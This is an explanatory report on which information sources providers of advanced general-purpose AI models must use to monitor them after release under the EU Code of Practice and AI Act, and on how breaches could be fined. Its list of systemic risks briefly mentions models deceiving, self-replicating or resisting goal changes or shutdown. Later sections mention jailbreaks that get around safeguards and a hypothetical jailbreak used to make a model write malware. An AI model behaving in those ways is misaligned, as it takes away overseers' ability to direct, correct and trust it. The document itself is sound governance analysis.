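# Information sources for monitoring general-purpose AI models after release under the EU Code of Practice

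## The Code, the law behind it and the purpose of monitoring after release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of such models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced ones. This last chapter (hereafter "the Code") consists of ten Commitments, divided into numbered Measures. Companies that sign it promise, among many other things, to keep monitoring a model after release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls this post-market monitoring, and it lasts from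 the day a model goes on the market until the company stops offering it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, binds everyone it covers, and the Code is one way to show compliance with it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the Act against model developers, which it does through the AI Office, its department for supervising them. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026) that developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their special duties.

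### Which models the Code covers

Most of the legal terms come from *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

Some of these models are classified as models "with systemic risk". The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* describes two ways a model can qualify. The first is by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The second is by being designated by the Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

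Systemic risk has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The risk must be specific to those high-end capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that depend on the model. A chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy to one customer does some harm, but this is not a systemic risk. So a company can, in principle, handle complaints poorly and still monitor systemic risk well, or handle complaints well and monitor systemic risk poorly.

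It is uncertain how many companies the 10^25 compute threshold covers. In a statement accompanying the Safety and Security chapter, the experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise or refine it.

### Models, systems and the people who use them

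The Act distinguishes a model from an "AI system", which takes an input and turns it into predictions, text, recommendations or decisions in an actual setting. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a GPT model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and tools. The Code addresses companies as makers of models, but in its second recital signatories recognise that they should also consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software around the model and the computing power available to it in use. In the Code, "model" generally covers the most advanced versions, the versions with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

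Four roles matter for monitoring. The provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a system around a model. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The end user is the person who interacts with the system. Article 3 does not define this last role.

Suppose a developer licenses its model to a software firm, which builds a tool for summarising medical records and sells it to a hospital. The developer is the model's provider, the software firm is the downstream provider, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor is the end user. If the same doctor goes home and asks a chatbot about a holiday, there is an end user but no deployer, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis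 of these categories, lists that exclusion among the boundaries that need careful reading. The roles matter for monitoring because the doctor at home may be using the developer's own service, while at work the software firm and the hospital stand between them, and the developer may never learn that a hospital was involved.

One company can hold several of these roles at once. The legal definition of "downstream provider" includes a firm that builds a system on its own model, although monitoring is harder when a firm builds on someone else's. A developer that sells only a finished chatbot is still subject to the rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system. Some purely internal uses are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

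### What the Act requires, and where monitoring comes in

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four special duties. Two of them, testing the model and protecting it against theft and intrusion, are only indirectly relevant to monitoring after release. The other two are the legal basis for all the Code's provisions on monitoring.

Article 55(1)(b) obliges providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. It covers risks that may stem from developing the model, from placing it on the market, or from its use. Article 55(1)(c) obliges them to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system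 that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Neither duty mentions post-market monitoring. For these models, the phrase appears in the European Commission's *Recital 114*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Recitals help courts and regulators interpret a law but create no duties of their own. This one gives monitoring as only one example in a list that begins "including for example", alongside risk-management policies and cooperation with other companies.

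Article 3 defines a "post-market monitoring system", but only for providers of AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* states that all providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, should have one. The legislators did not write such a requirement for general-purpose models, although they evidently knew how to.

The Code turns post-market monitoring, which the Act mentions as an example, into a commitment for the companies that sign. In Measure 3.5, signatories undertake to conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring", and in Measure 1.2 they commit to doing so continuously for as long as the model is on offer.

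Meta considered the Code as a whole an overreach. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign, and complained of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", in a post reproduced in Mondaq's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. The complaint has some merit on monitoring, since no article explicitly requires model providers to do it. But Article 55(1)(b) does cover risks from a model's use, and it is hard to see how a company could assess those without collecting information about use. Some monitoring therefore seems to follow from the Act itself, though the Act does not specify how much or from which sources.

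### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. Six are large American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European signatories. The other thirteen are Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, were not on the list. The list had shrunk slightly since 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* put the first group at about 26 companies.

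The 22 companies on this list do not necessarily all monitor systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers that neither develop such a model nor intend to may choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter. The public list does not show which of them signed it, though this probably makes little difference for several of the smaller firms. The most important providers are easier to identify. The drafting chairs named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of what the chapter covers, and xAI expressly signed the chapter. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the Code. Meta and the Chinese developers have not signed, so only the Act applies to them where their models meet its criteria.

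### The risks that signatories watch for

Every signatory's list of systemic risks starts with four that the Code calls "specified systemic risks". Signatories identify any others that their model poses themselves.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.** The model helps someone to carry out an attack or contributes to an accident, for instance by making such weapons much easier for a newcomer to design or acquire.
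- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters mention deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed as possible origins.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

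These four risks leave very different kinds of evidence. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen is one user among many millions and has no reason to report the conversation. The Code's description of manipulation stresses cases in which people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it, so they would not complain about it. A company that relied on complaints would therefore monitor at least two of the four risks poorly.

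Beyond these, signatories look for further systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they have to draw on include risks to democratic processes, privacy and public mental health, and risks from sexual images made without consent.

### What monitoring is for

Before release, a signatory judges whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, using criteria in its Framework, which describes how it manages such risks. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring to gather information relevant to whether that judgement could change. If the company finds that the risks are no longer acceptable, it has to act, and its options include taking the model off the market.

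The company must also use monitoring to help decide whether to update the Model Report, the document in which it justifies to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The justification may rest, for example, on an assumption about how people will use the model, which the company can check after release.

The remaining purpose is to improve forecasts. In its Framework, a signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier (a defined level of dangerous capability) that any of its models has reached so far. Signatories promise only "best efforts" to gather information that would improve these forecasts. They have to try, but a forecast that monitoring did little to improve is not in itself a breach.

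Tests before release cannot provide all this information, for two reasons. The first appears in recital 111, reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, which says that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market". The second is that tests cannot fully show what people will do with those capabilities. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child abuse material had appeared on the platform. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not under the AI Act. A good test before release might well have shown that the tool could produce such images. But it could not have established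 how many people would ask for them, whose photographs they would use, or how far the results would spread on a social network, because there was no use to observe until the tool was public.

### Monitoring and incident reporting

Monitoring is separate from serious incident reporting, which the Code covers in Commitment 9. Monitoring is continuous and concerns risk, so a signatory has to do it even if no harm occurs. The signatory uses the findings first in its own assessment and shares them with the AI Office mainly through the Model Report. Incident reporting begins with a harm, which the signatory must report directly to the authorities by a deadline. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach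 of fundamental-rights rules.

Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline of their own. They can be a reason to update the Model Report, and if a related incident occurs later, the company has to report any pattern of near misses it detected through monitoring.

In practice, incident reporting depends heavily on monitoring. In the Code's tenth recital, signatories acknowledge that they cannot reconstruct an incident purely in retrospect, because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they hear of it. Monitoring also affects when reports are due, because each deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurs. A company that monitors less closely will therefore tend to learn of incidents later and have later deadlines.

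## Which information sources the Code requires and which it only lists

After releasing a model, signatories must learn enough to judge whether its systemic risks are still acceptable, but the Code requires them to use only a few sources. They must monitor the model inside their own products, give access to independent external evaluators (testers with no ties to the company), and check some outside sources for serious incidents. Most other channels, including user feedback, bug bounties and forum monitoring, appear only as examples. Signatories must consider these but may leave one out for a good reason.

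The main rules are Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring, and Measure 9.1, on identifying serious incidents. Both are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose recitals, glossary and appendices also affect how much the two measures require.

### The eleven exemplary methods

Measure 3.5 gives eleven "examples of post-market monitoring methods". Some overlap with stricter rules elsewhere in the Code, as the last column of the table shows.

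| | Method, in paraphrase | Main supplier of the information | Stricter rule on similar ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect feedback from end users | People who use the model | None |
| 2 | Provide reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Anyone with a concern | Measure 9.1 (tell third parties about channels); Appendix 4.5 (channels for security problems) |
| 3 | Provide forms for reporting incidents, serious or not | People who experience or witness an incident | Measure 9.1 (make it easier to report serious incidents) |
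| 4 | Offer bug bounties | Security researchers and hobbyists | Appendix 4.5 (bounties for network security) |
| 5 | Set up community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards | Researchers and volunteers | None |
| 6 | Talk frequently with affected groups | People whom the model affects, whether or not they use it | None |
| 7 | Watch software repositories, known malware, public forums and/or social media for patterns of use | Public traces of use | Measure 9.1 (review outside sources for serious incidents) |
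| 8 | Support scientific study of the model with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers | Outside researchers | Measure 3.5 (access for independent evaluators) |
| 9 | Log and analyse inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, for instance with watermarks or metadata | The signatory's own records | Measure 3.5 (monitoring of the signatory's own products) |
| 10 | Collect information on breaches of the model's use restrictions and on incidents that follow | The signatory's own records, customers and outside reports | None |
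| 11 | Monitor aspects of the model that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought | The signatory's own records | Measure 3.5 (evaluators see chains of thought, if available) |

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find and report flaws. A chain of thought is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

How strongly this list binds signatories depends mainly on the phrase "take into account". Monitoring must take the eleven methods into account, which means that signatories have to consider them when deciding how to monitor. A company would be in breach if it never looked at the list, but not if it considered a bounty and rejected it for a sound reason.

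The Code also uses "take into account" elsewhere, where it clearly means more than noticing something. For instance, if a signatory cannot find a qualified outside evaluator before release, it must take the resulting uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Mentioning the uncertainty and then deciding as if there were none would not meet this requirement. Likewise, ticking off all eleven methods on a checklist would not show that a company had considered what each one could reveal.

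The last two examples on the list are joined by "and/or", so a signatory may use one, several or all of the eleven methods. Since these are only examples, it may also use methods not on the list. In theory it could use none of the eleven, but this is hard to imagine because the list covers nearly everything from a company's own logs to public forums.

Short summaries easily blur the distinction between what the Code requires and what it gives as examples. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a guide for industry professionals, says that signatories "must" conduct monitoring and lists in brackets what monitoring consists of: user feedback, dialogues with affected groups and information about breaches. A compliance officer relying on this guide could conclude that all three are compulsory.

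### How strong each duty is

Measure 3.5 contains five duties. The strongest is to conduct "appropriate" monitoring for each systemic risk that a signatory has identified, without exception. Small companies may ask the AI Office for support, but they must still do the monitoring. Monitoring must gather information about the model's capabilities (what it can do), propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) "and/or" effects.

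Taken alone, that "and/or" would let a company study only a model's capabilities. This would defeat the purpose of monitoring, since a new use of a model can make a risk unacceptable even if the model's capabilities have not changed. Every signatory therefore has this duty, but there is a lot of room to argue about what it requires.

The duty to monitor the model inside the signatory's own products is more concrete, and applies whenever the signatory provides or deploys an AI system that contains the model. A developer with a chatbot and a coding assistant has to monitor the model in both. Because the duty covers deployment, it also seems to extend to tools that only the developer's staff use, provided the underlying model is already on the market. The Measure does not prescribe a technique, so a company could log conversations, study samples of them or test the running product.

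A developer that only licenses its model to other companies may have no such products, in which case this duty does not apply. The developers that see the least of how people use their models therefore have the fewest specific sources they must use. In the fifth recital, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with the companies that build on their models and say that this may involve agreements to share information, but Measure 3.5 does not require such agreements.

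Signatories must also give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought where available. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on who should count as an evaluator, covering qualifications and independence.

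A signatory does not have to give evaluators access to a "similarly safe or safer" model, but must still monitor it in other ways. To qualify, a model must be no more capable than an already assessed reference model, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a model that had improved only in hacking could be exempt for biological risk but not for cyber offence. Even when the exception does not apply, access does not guarantee information, because evaluators decide what to test and may find or publish little.

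The duty to take the eleven methods into account is weaker, because it governs how a signatory makes its decision but not the result. The "best efforts" duty to improve forecasts of risk tiers is the weakest, and the Code names no specific source for it.

### What Measure 9.1 adds for serious incidents

For serious incidents, signatories must consider the eleven methods and, under Measure 9.1, also review other sources of information. The measure lists police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases (public collections of reported AI failures) as examples.

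A company must carry out the review but may choose its sources. Under Measure 3.5, it may decide not to watch social media for patterns of use. It may also leave social media out of its search for serious incidents if it checks news reports and incident databases instead, but it may not ignore outside sources altogether. Relying only on research papers would be hard to defend, because they would probably report a death or a power cut far too late. Measure 9.1 does not set how often the company must search, but Commitment 9 requires "appropriate processes" for tracking incidents and reporting them without undue delay, which a yearly search would hardly satisfy.

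#### Whether a signatory may have no reporting channel

Signatories must also make it easier for users, downstream providers and other third parties to report serious incidents by informing them of direct reporting channels, "if available". It is not obvious whether "if available" allows a signatory to have no channel at all.

Read literally, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell people about existing reporting channels, but not to create any. Reporting channels and incident forms are also among the examples in Measure 3.5, which a signatory may decline after considering them. It would be odd if Measure 9.1 made them compulsory without saying so.

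The Code's Copyright chapter makes a complaint channel compulsory. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories must name a contact for rightsholders and give them an easy way to complain. A separate working group drafted that chapter, so the difference in wording from Measure 9.1 is only modest evidence of what that measure's drafters intended.

A signatory without its own reporting channel must still tell people about any suitable channel the authorities have, because Measure 9.1 covers reports to the signatory "or" to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of the drafting group were still urging the AI Office to set up a whistleblower channel, and uncertainty about official channels may partly explain the words "if available". Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower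 tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. A signatory can therefore hardly tell downstream providers that no channel is available, though it is less clear whether an ordinary user could report a serious incident through any of the three.

Other parts of the Code make it harder for a company to go without a general reporting channel. Appendix 4.5 lists secure channels through which outsiders can report security problems, and Measure 3.5 presupposes that signatories have a public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. A company without a general channel would also have to explain how else it would learn of incidents. If someone died after months of conversations with a chatbot, relatives might be the first to suspect a connection. If they had no way to report it, the company might find out only if a journalist covered the story.

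"If available" probably permits a signatory to have no incident channel of its own, but the signatory still needs a reliable way of hearing about incidents.

### Bug bounties as a security measure

Bug bounties appear in two places in the Code. Measure 3.5 includes them as a method of monitoring but does not specify what kind of flaw they should reward. Appendix 4.5 includes them in the protection of models against theft and unauthorised access. Signatories have to confirm that this protection works by meeting seven objectives, including validating the integrity of their network software. For that objective, the Appendix lists a competitive bounty programme for "public-facing endpoints", where outsiders' computers connect to the company's.

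A company could run an excellent security bounty and still learn very little from it about misuse. Such a bounty clearly covers the discovery of a route from a login page to the servers that store the model. It may not cover a researcher getting the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because that exposes a weakness in the model's safeguards rather than in the network.

The rule in Appendix 4.5 is stricter than the one in Measure 3.5. Signatories are to use the bounty "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Measure 6.2 lets them deviate from this rule, for instance because of how their organisation or infrastructure works, but they must then find an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in the Model Report. A company that does not use a bounty for monitoring under Measure 3.5 needs a good reason, but the Code does not specifically require it to put that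 reason in the Model Report.

A company that decides a security bounty is not "appropriate" in its case probably still needs a substitute. The words "as appropriate" qualify only the bounty, so the objective still applies and the company would have to validate its network software some other way. A contract with a firm that regularly tries to break in might be enough.

A model is exempt from these security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. The rules also stop applying once a signatory releases its own model's parameters to the public, because they no longer need protection from theft. Post-market monitoring continues in both cases.

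### Whether a common practice can become a duty

A signatory's monitoring has to be "appropriate", and the meaning of that word can change with industry practice. For example, Measure 3.5 lists paying outsiders for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only as an example. But if nearly every large developer offers such bounties in two years, a signatory without one might find it harder to show that its monitoring is appropriate.

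The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate such risks "at any given point in time". The state of the art goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

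Under these definitions, a common method is not necessarily best practice. Developers might run bounties because they are cheap or help with recruitment, without believing bounties are the best way to find jailbreaks. Still, wide use is some evidence of acceptance. If the drafting chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers is about right, a handful of companies could establish best practice through what they do. These companies need not be signatories, since the definition refers to all providers of systemic-risk models.

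Once a bounty is best practice, a signatory without one needs something at least as good. It could, for example, pay a large team of specialists to attack the model throughout the year. The sixth recital supports this flexibility, because it says that providers who achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means should get recognition. Bounties could therefore raise the standard that every signatory must meet without becoming compulsory.

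The first recital may raise the standard further. In it, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few monitoring methods could conclusively rule out that a model helps with cyberattacks. A company that only copied its competitors might therefore fall short, although a recital with the word "often" does not set a fixed rule.

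The word "necessary" in the definition of "appropriate" seems to be a better test than the number of companies that use a method. A bounty that would only repeat what evaluators and in-house testers already find is not necessary. But a signatory can hardly leave out a method that supplies the only evidence about some risk, even if no other company uses it.

The AI Office can also influence what companies regard as good practice. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, it explained to signatories at a meeting on 17 July 2026 how analysing the use of released models can support monitoring. The presentation is not a binding interpretation, but signatories accept in the ninth recital that the Code is to be read together with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. A company that does not analyse usage should probably expect questions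 about it.

### The literal and the purposive reading

The list in Measure 3.5 has two main readings. On the literal reading, the eleven methods are examples, and a signatory has done its duty once it has considered them. On the purposive reading, the signatory's sources must be good enough to detect a change in risk, and the list helps to judge whether they are.

The wording favours the literal reading, and so does a comparison with other parts of the Code. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum set, so the drafters could have made the eleven methods compulsory by writing that monitoring will use methods "including" these, but they did not. Nor did they copy Measure 6.2, under which a company that omits a listed security measure must replace it. There is also a practical case for flexibility. For example, a developer that sells only to businesses may have no direct contact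 with end users, and so no easy way to collect their feedback.

The purposive reading also has support in the text. In the ninth recital, signatories agree to interpret every Measure in light of the Code's purpose of tracking and reducing systemic risks. The recital calls this particularly important because AI develops so quickly. EU law has a related principle, *effet utile*, which favours the interpretation that gives a rule practical effect. The duty to take the list into account would have almost no effect if a company could satisfy it by writing "considered and rejected" for each of the eleven items.

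The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how to combine these approaches. It interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It then considers proportionality and *effet utile*. The same method would work for the dispute about Measure 3.5, though the paper does not settle that dispute because it is not about monitoring.

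Proportionality limits how much monitoring a purposive reading of the Code can require. Almost any source would give a company some useful information, so usefulness alone cannot make a source compulsory. According to the third recital, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. This makes it easier for a company to defend a gap in its monitoring if its model poses little risk, but helps much less if the model is close to an unacceptable level of risk.

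A purely literal reading also has a serious weakness. Measure 3.5 leaves signatories discretion, so the company that would pay for a new source also decides whether it needs one. It may be reluctant to look for evidence that could force it to withdraw a profitable product. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise a similar worry about the AI Act's reliance on codes and standards. They argue that extensive discretion for providers, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

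Disagreement about such provisions is normal at this stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) quotes the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, as saying that many of the most consequential rules on general-purpose AI allow more than one reasonable interpretation.

The most convincing view of Measure 3.5 combines the literal reading, that none of the eleven methods is compulsory in itself, with the purposive reading, that a company's sources together must be able to show whether each systemic risk has become unacceptable. If those sources leave an important gap, the company has to close it, though it can choose how.

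### A worked example

A hypothetical signatory offers a chatbot and also lets other companies send requests to its model from their own software. It monitors usage of both services and gives independent evaluators access to the model, but it has no bug bounty and does not monitor forums. Whether it complies depends mostly on what it can show about the two missing sources.

The sources the company does use cover the most concrete duties in Measure 3.5, provided it has set them up properly. Its usage monitoring must include the chatbot and any tools that its own staff use. It must give the evaluators adequate free access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and publish its criteria for selecting them.

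The company can probably defend the lack of a bounty for jailbreaks. It would have to explain what a bounty might have revealed and how it gets that information instead. A good explanation would be that evaluators and in-house testers look for jailbreaks all year, while usage monitoring shows which ones people use. If the evaluators study only biological risks, however, this explanation would be weak for cyber offence. Cost would be a weak reason for one of the world's largest AI developers, though proportionality gives it more weight for a small company.

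The lack of forum monitoring is harder to defend. Usage monitoring shows what people do on the company's own services, but not what they do with the results afterwards. The company might see someone ask for help with an innocent-looking program and never learn that the program became part of a cyberattack. It may also see little of what happens inside its customers' products. It could fill these gaps in other ways, such as paying a security firm for reports on how criminals use AI or getting customers to agree to report signs of misuse. If it did none of this, it would struggle to show that its monitoring was appropriate for cyber offence, even though no rule specifically requires it to monitor forums.

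The company has further duties outside Measure 3.5. Although it has decided not to monitor forums, Measure 9.1 still requires it to review outside sources for serious incidents. It must also tell users and customers about the available channels for reporting incidents. Unless its model is exempt from the security rules, it must replace the security bounty with another way to validate its network software and justify this in its Model Report.

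If the AI Office, which can impose fines, asked a company how it assesses risks, the company would need records. The company's Framework describes this only at a high level. Measure 10.1 requires the company to keep more detailed records of the processes, measures and key decisions that form part of its risk assessment, and of its justifications for relying on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative approach.

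The duty to keep justifications covers the methods a company uses, not the ones it rejects. But a decision not to monitor forums would probably count as a "key decision" if forums could have changed the company's view of a systemic risk. Without a record of that decision, the company would also struggle to prove that it had taken the eleven methods into account.

The Code does not prescribe a format, and the company may wait to gather the material until the AI Office asks for it. It would still be wise for the company to write down its reasons when it makes the decision, because reasons written after the AI Office asks would be much less convincing. For each of the eleven methods, a short note could state which risks the method might help identify or assess, what other source covers them, and who decided to use or reject it.

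The company has to revisit its reasons for not monitoring a source, because Measure 1.3 requires it to reassess its Framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the Framework has become materially inadequate. For example, if it discovered that a jailbreak had circulated on a public forum for two months before its usage monitoring detected it, it could no longer argue that monitoring forums would add no new information. It would have to start monitoring them or find another way to learn about such jailbreaks sooner.

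## What happens if a provider leaves a source out

The AI Office cannot fine a company just for breaching Measure 3.5, because the power to fine comes from the AI Act, not the Code. Leaving out a source becomes a legal problem if it puts the company in breach of its duties under Article 55, or if the company misleads the AI Office about the omission.

### What signing the Code changes

Article 55(2) lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show that it meets those duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission requests from a European standards organisation, and none yet exists for these models. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

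Following the Code does not create a "presumption of conformity", which would require the Commission to treat a signatory as compliant unless the Commission could show otherwise. Commentators disagree about this, but Article 55(2) grants the presumption only to companies that comply with a harmonised standard, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. It says only that companies may rely on codes to demonstrate compliance. The Code's objectives also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

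This dispute matters less for a company with a gap in its monitoring, because even a presumption would protect only a company that had followed the Code.

Article 55(2) refers to an "approved" code, but Article 56 contains two procedures that could count as approval. One is an assessment of whether the code adequately covers the duties in the Act. The AI Office and the AI Board, where member states are represented, both published positive assessments on 1 August 2025. Under an amended wording, shown beside the original in Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Commission makes this assessment and must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

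The other procedure is an implementing act, a binding decision in which the Commission approves a code and gives it "general validity within the Union". The Commission does not appear to have adopted one for the Code. In its July 2025 guidelines, it accepted a positive assessment as sufficient, so signatories can already rely on the Code.

It is unclear what general validity would add. One plausible reading is that the Code would become the only acceptable way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that refused to sign. Until then, those companies may choose their own way of doing so.

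### Companies that have not signed

Meta and other non-signatories cannot breach Measure 3.5, but they must still comply with Article 55. The Commission expects them to report how they do so, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information than signatories. The Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments.

If asked about its monitoring, a provider that has not signed the Code would probably discuss the same eleven methods. The easiest way to show that an alternative is adequate is to compare it with the Code, and an official testing the answer would have the Code's list at hand.

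A signatory that departs from Measure 3.5 would probably need to show in some other way that it met the Act's requirements on that point, because it cannot rely on a Measure it did not follow. The Act does not state this explicitly, but the Commission takes the same view of companies that opt out of a whole chapter of the Code.

### From a missing source to a fine

In the earlier example, a signatory does not monitor forums and misses a jailbreak for two months. If criminals used that jailbreak to make the signatory's model write malware, the Commission could use any or all of four main powers, in any order.

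Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the company for documents and explanations. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine. For example, a company that claims to monitor forums when one employee only occasionally looks at Reddit risks a fine for that answer, even if its risk assessment is adequate. Admitting that it does not monitor forums, and explaining why, is not itself an offence.

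**Evaluations (Article 92).** The Commission can test the model itself if the company's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules have been in force since 10 August 2026. They cover technical access to the model and the selection of independent experts, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluation could show that the jailbreak works and that the malware is dangerous, which might contradict the company's Model Report. The Commission would still need documents or witnesses to establish which sources the company had been watching.

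Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn. The clause on making a provider comply with its duties mentions Articles 53 and 54, on matters such as documentation and copyright, but not Article 55. Article 93 would therefore be an awkward basis for directly ordering a provider to start monitoring forums.

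A negotiated solution seems more likely. During talks with the Commission, the company could offer to add forum monitoring, and the Commission could make that offer binding if monitoring counts as mitigating the risk. Forum monitoring, which the Code gives only as an example, would then be compulsory for that company.

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million figure is the higher one only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

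The Commission could fine the company for the missing source itself only if it found that the company had breached Article 55 intentionally or negligently. In the forum example, the Commission would probably argue that the company had failed to assess a systemic risk properly. The company could reply that its other sources were good enough and that forum monitoring might have missed the jailbreak too. The two-month delay would help the Commission's case but would hardly prove it.

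A breach of the duty to keep track of serious incidents would be easier to prove. If several newspapers reported that a chatbot had contributed to a death, and the developer had no record of it because nobody there followed the news, the developer would struggle to explain how it was keeping track.

A written record of why a company left out a source is useful evidence against negligence if the reasons are good. The record also shows that the company knew about the gap, so it might be used against the company if the reasons were weak or the company never revisited them after a warning.

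When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also consider commitments the company made under a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine, but the Commission has indicated that implementing the Code may lower it. A company that signed the Code and then ignored the relevant Measure would have a poor claim to a reduction. Before any fine, the company can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. Afterwards, it can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

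### How the AI Office could learn of a gap

Outsiders can't easily tell which sources a company monitors. They may notice that it reacted late to a jailbreak or ignored a report, but this could have many causes. The AI Office therefore depends a good deal on what the company discloses and on people with inside knowledge of it.

Under Article 56, the AI Office aims to ensure that participants in a code of practice regularly report what they have done and the results. A provider may therefore face questions about its monitoring even if nothing has gone wrong.

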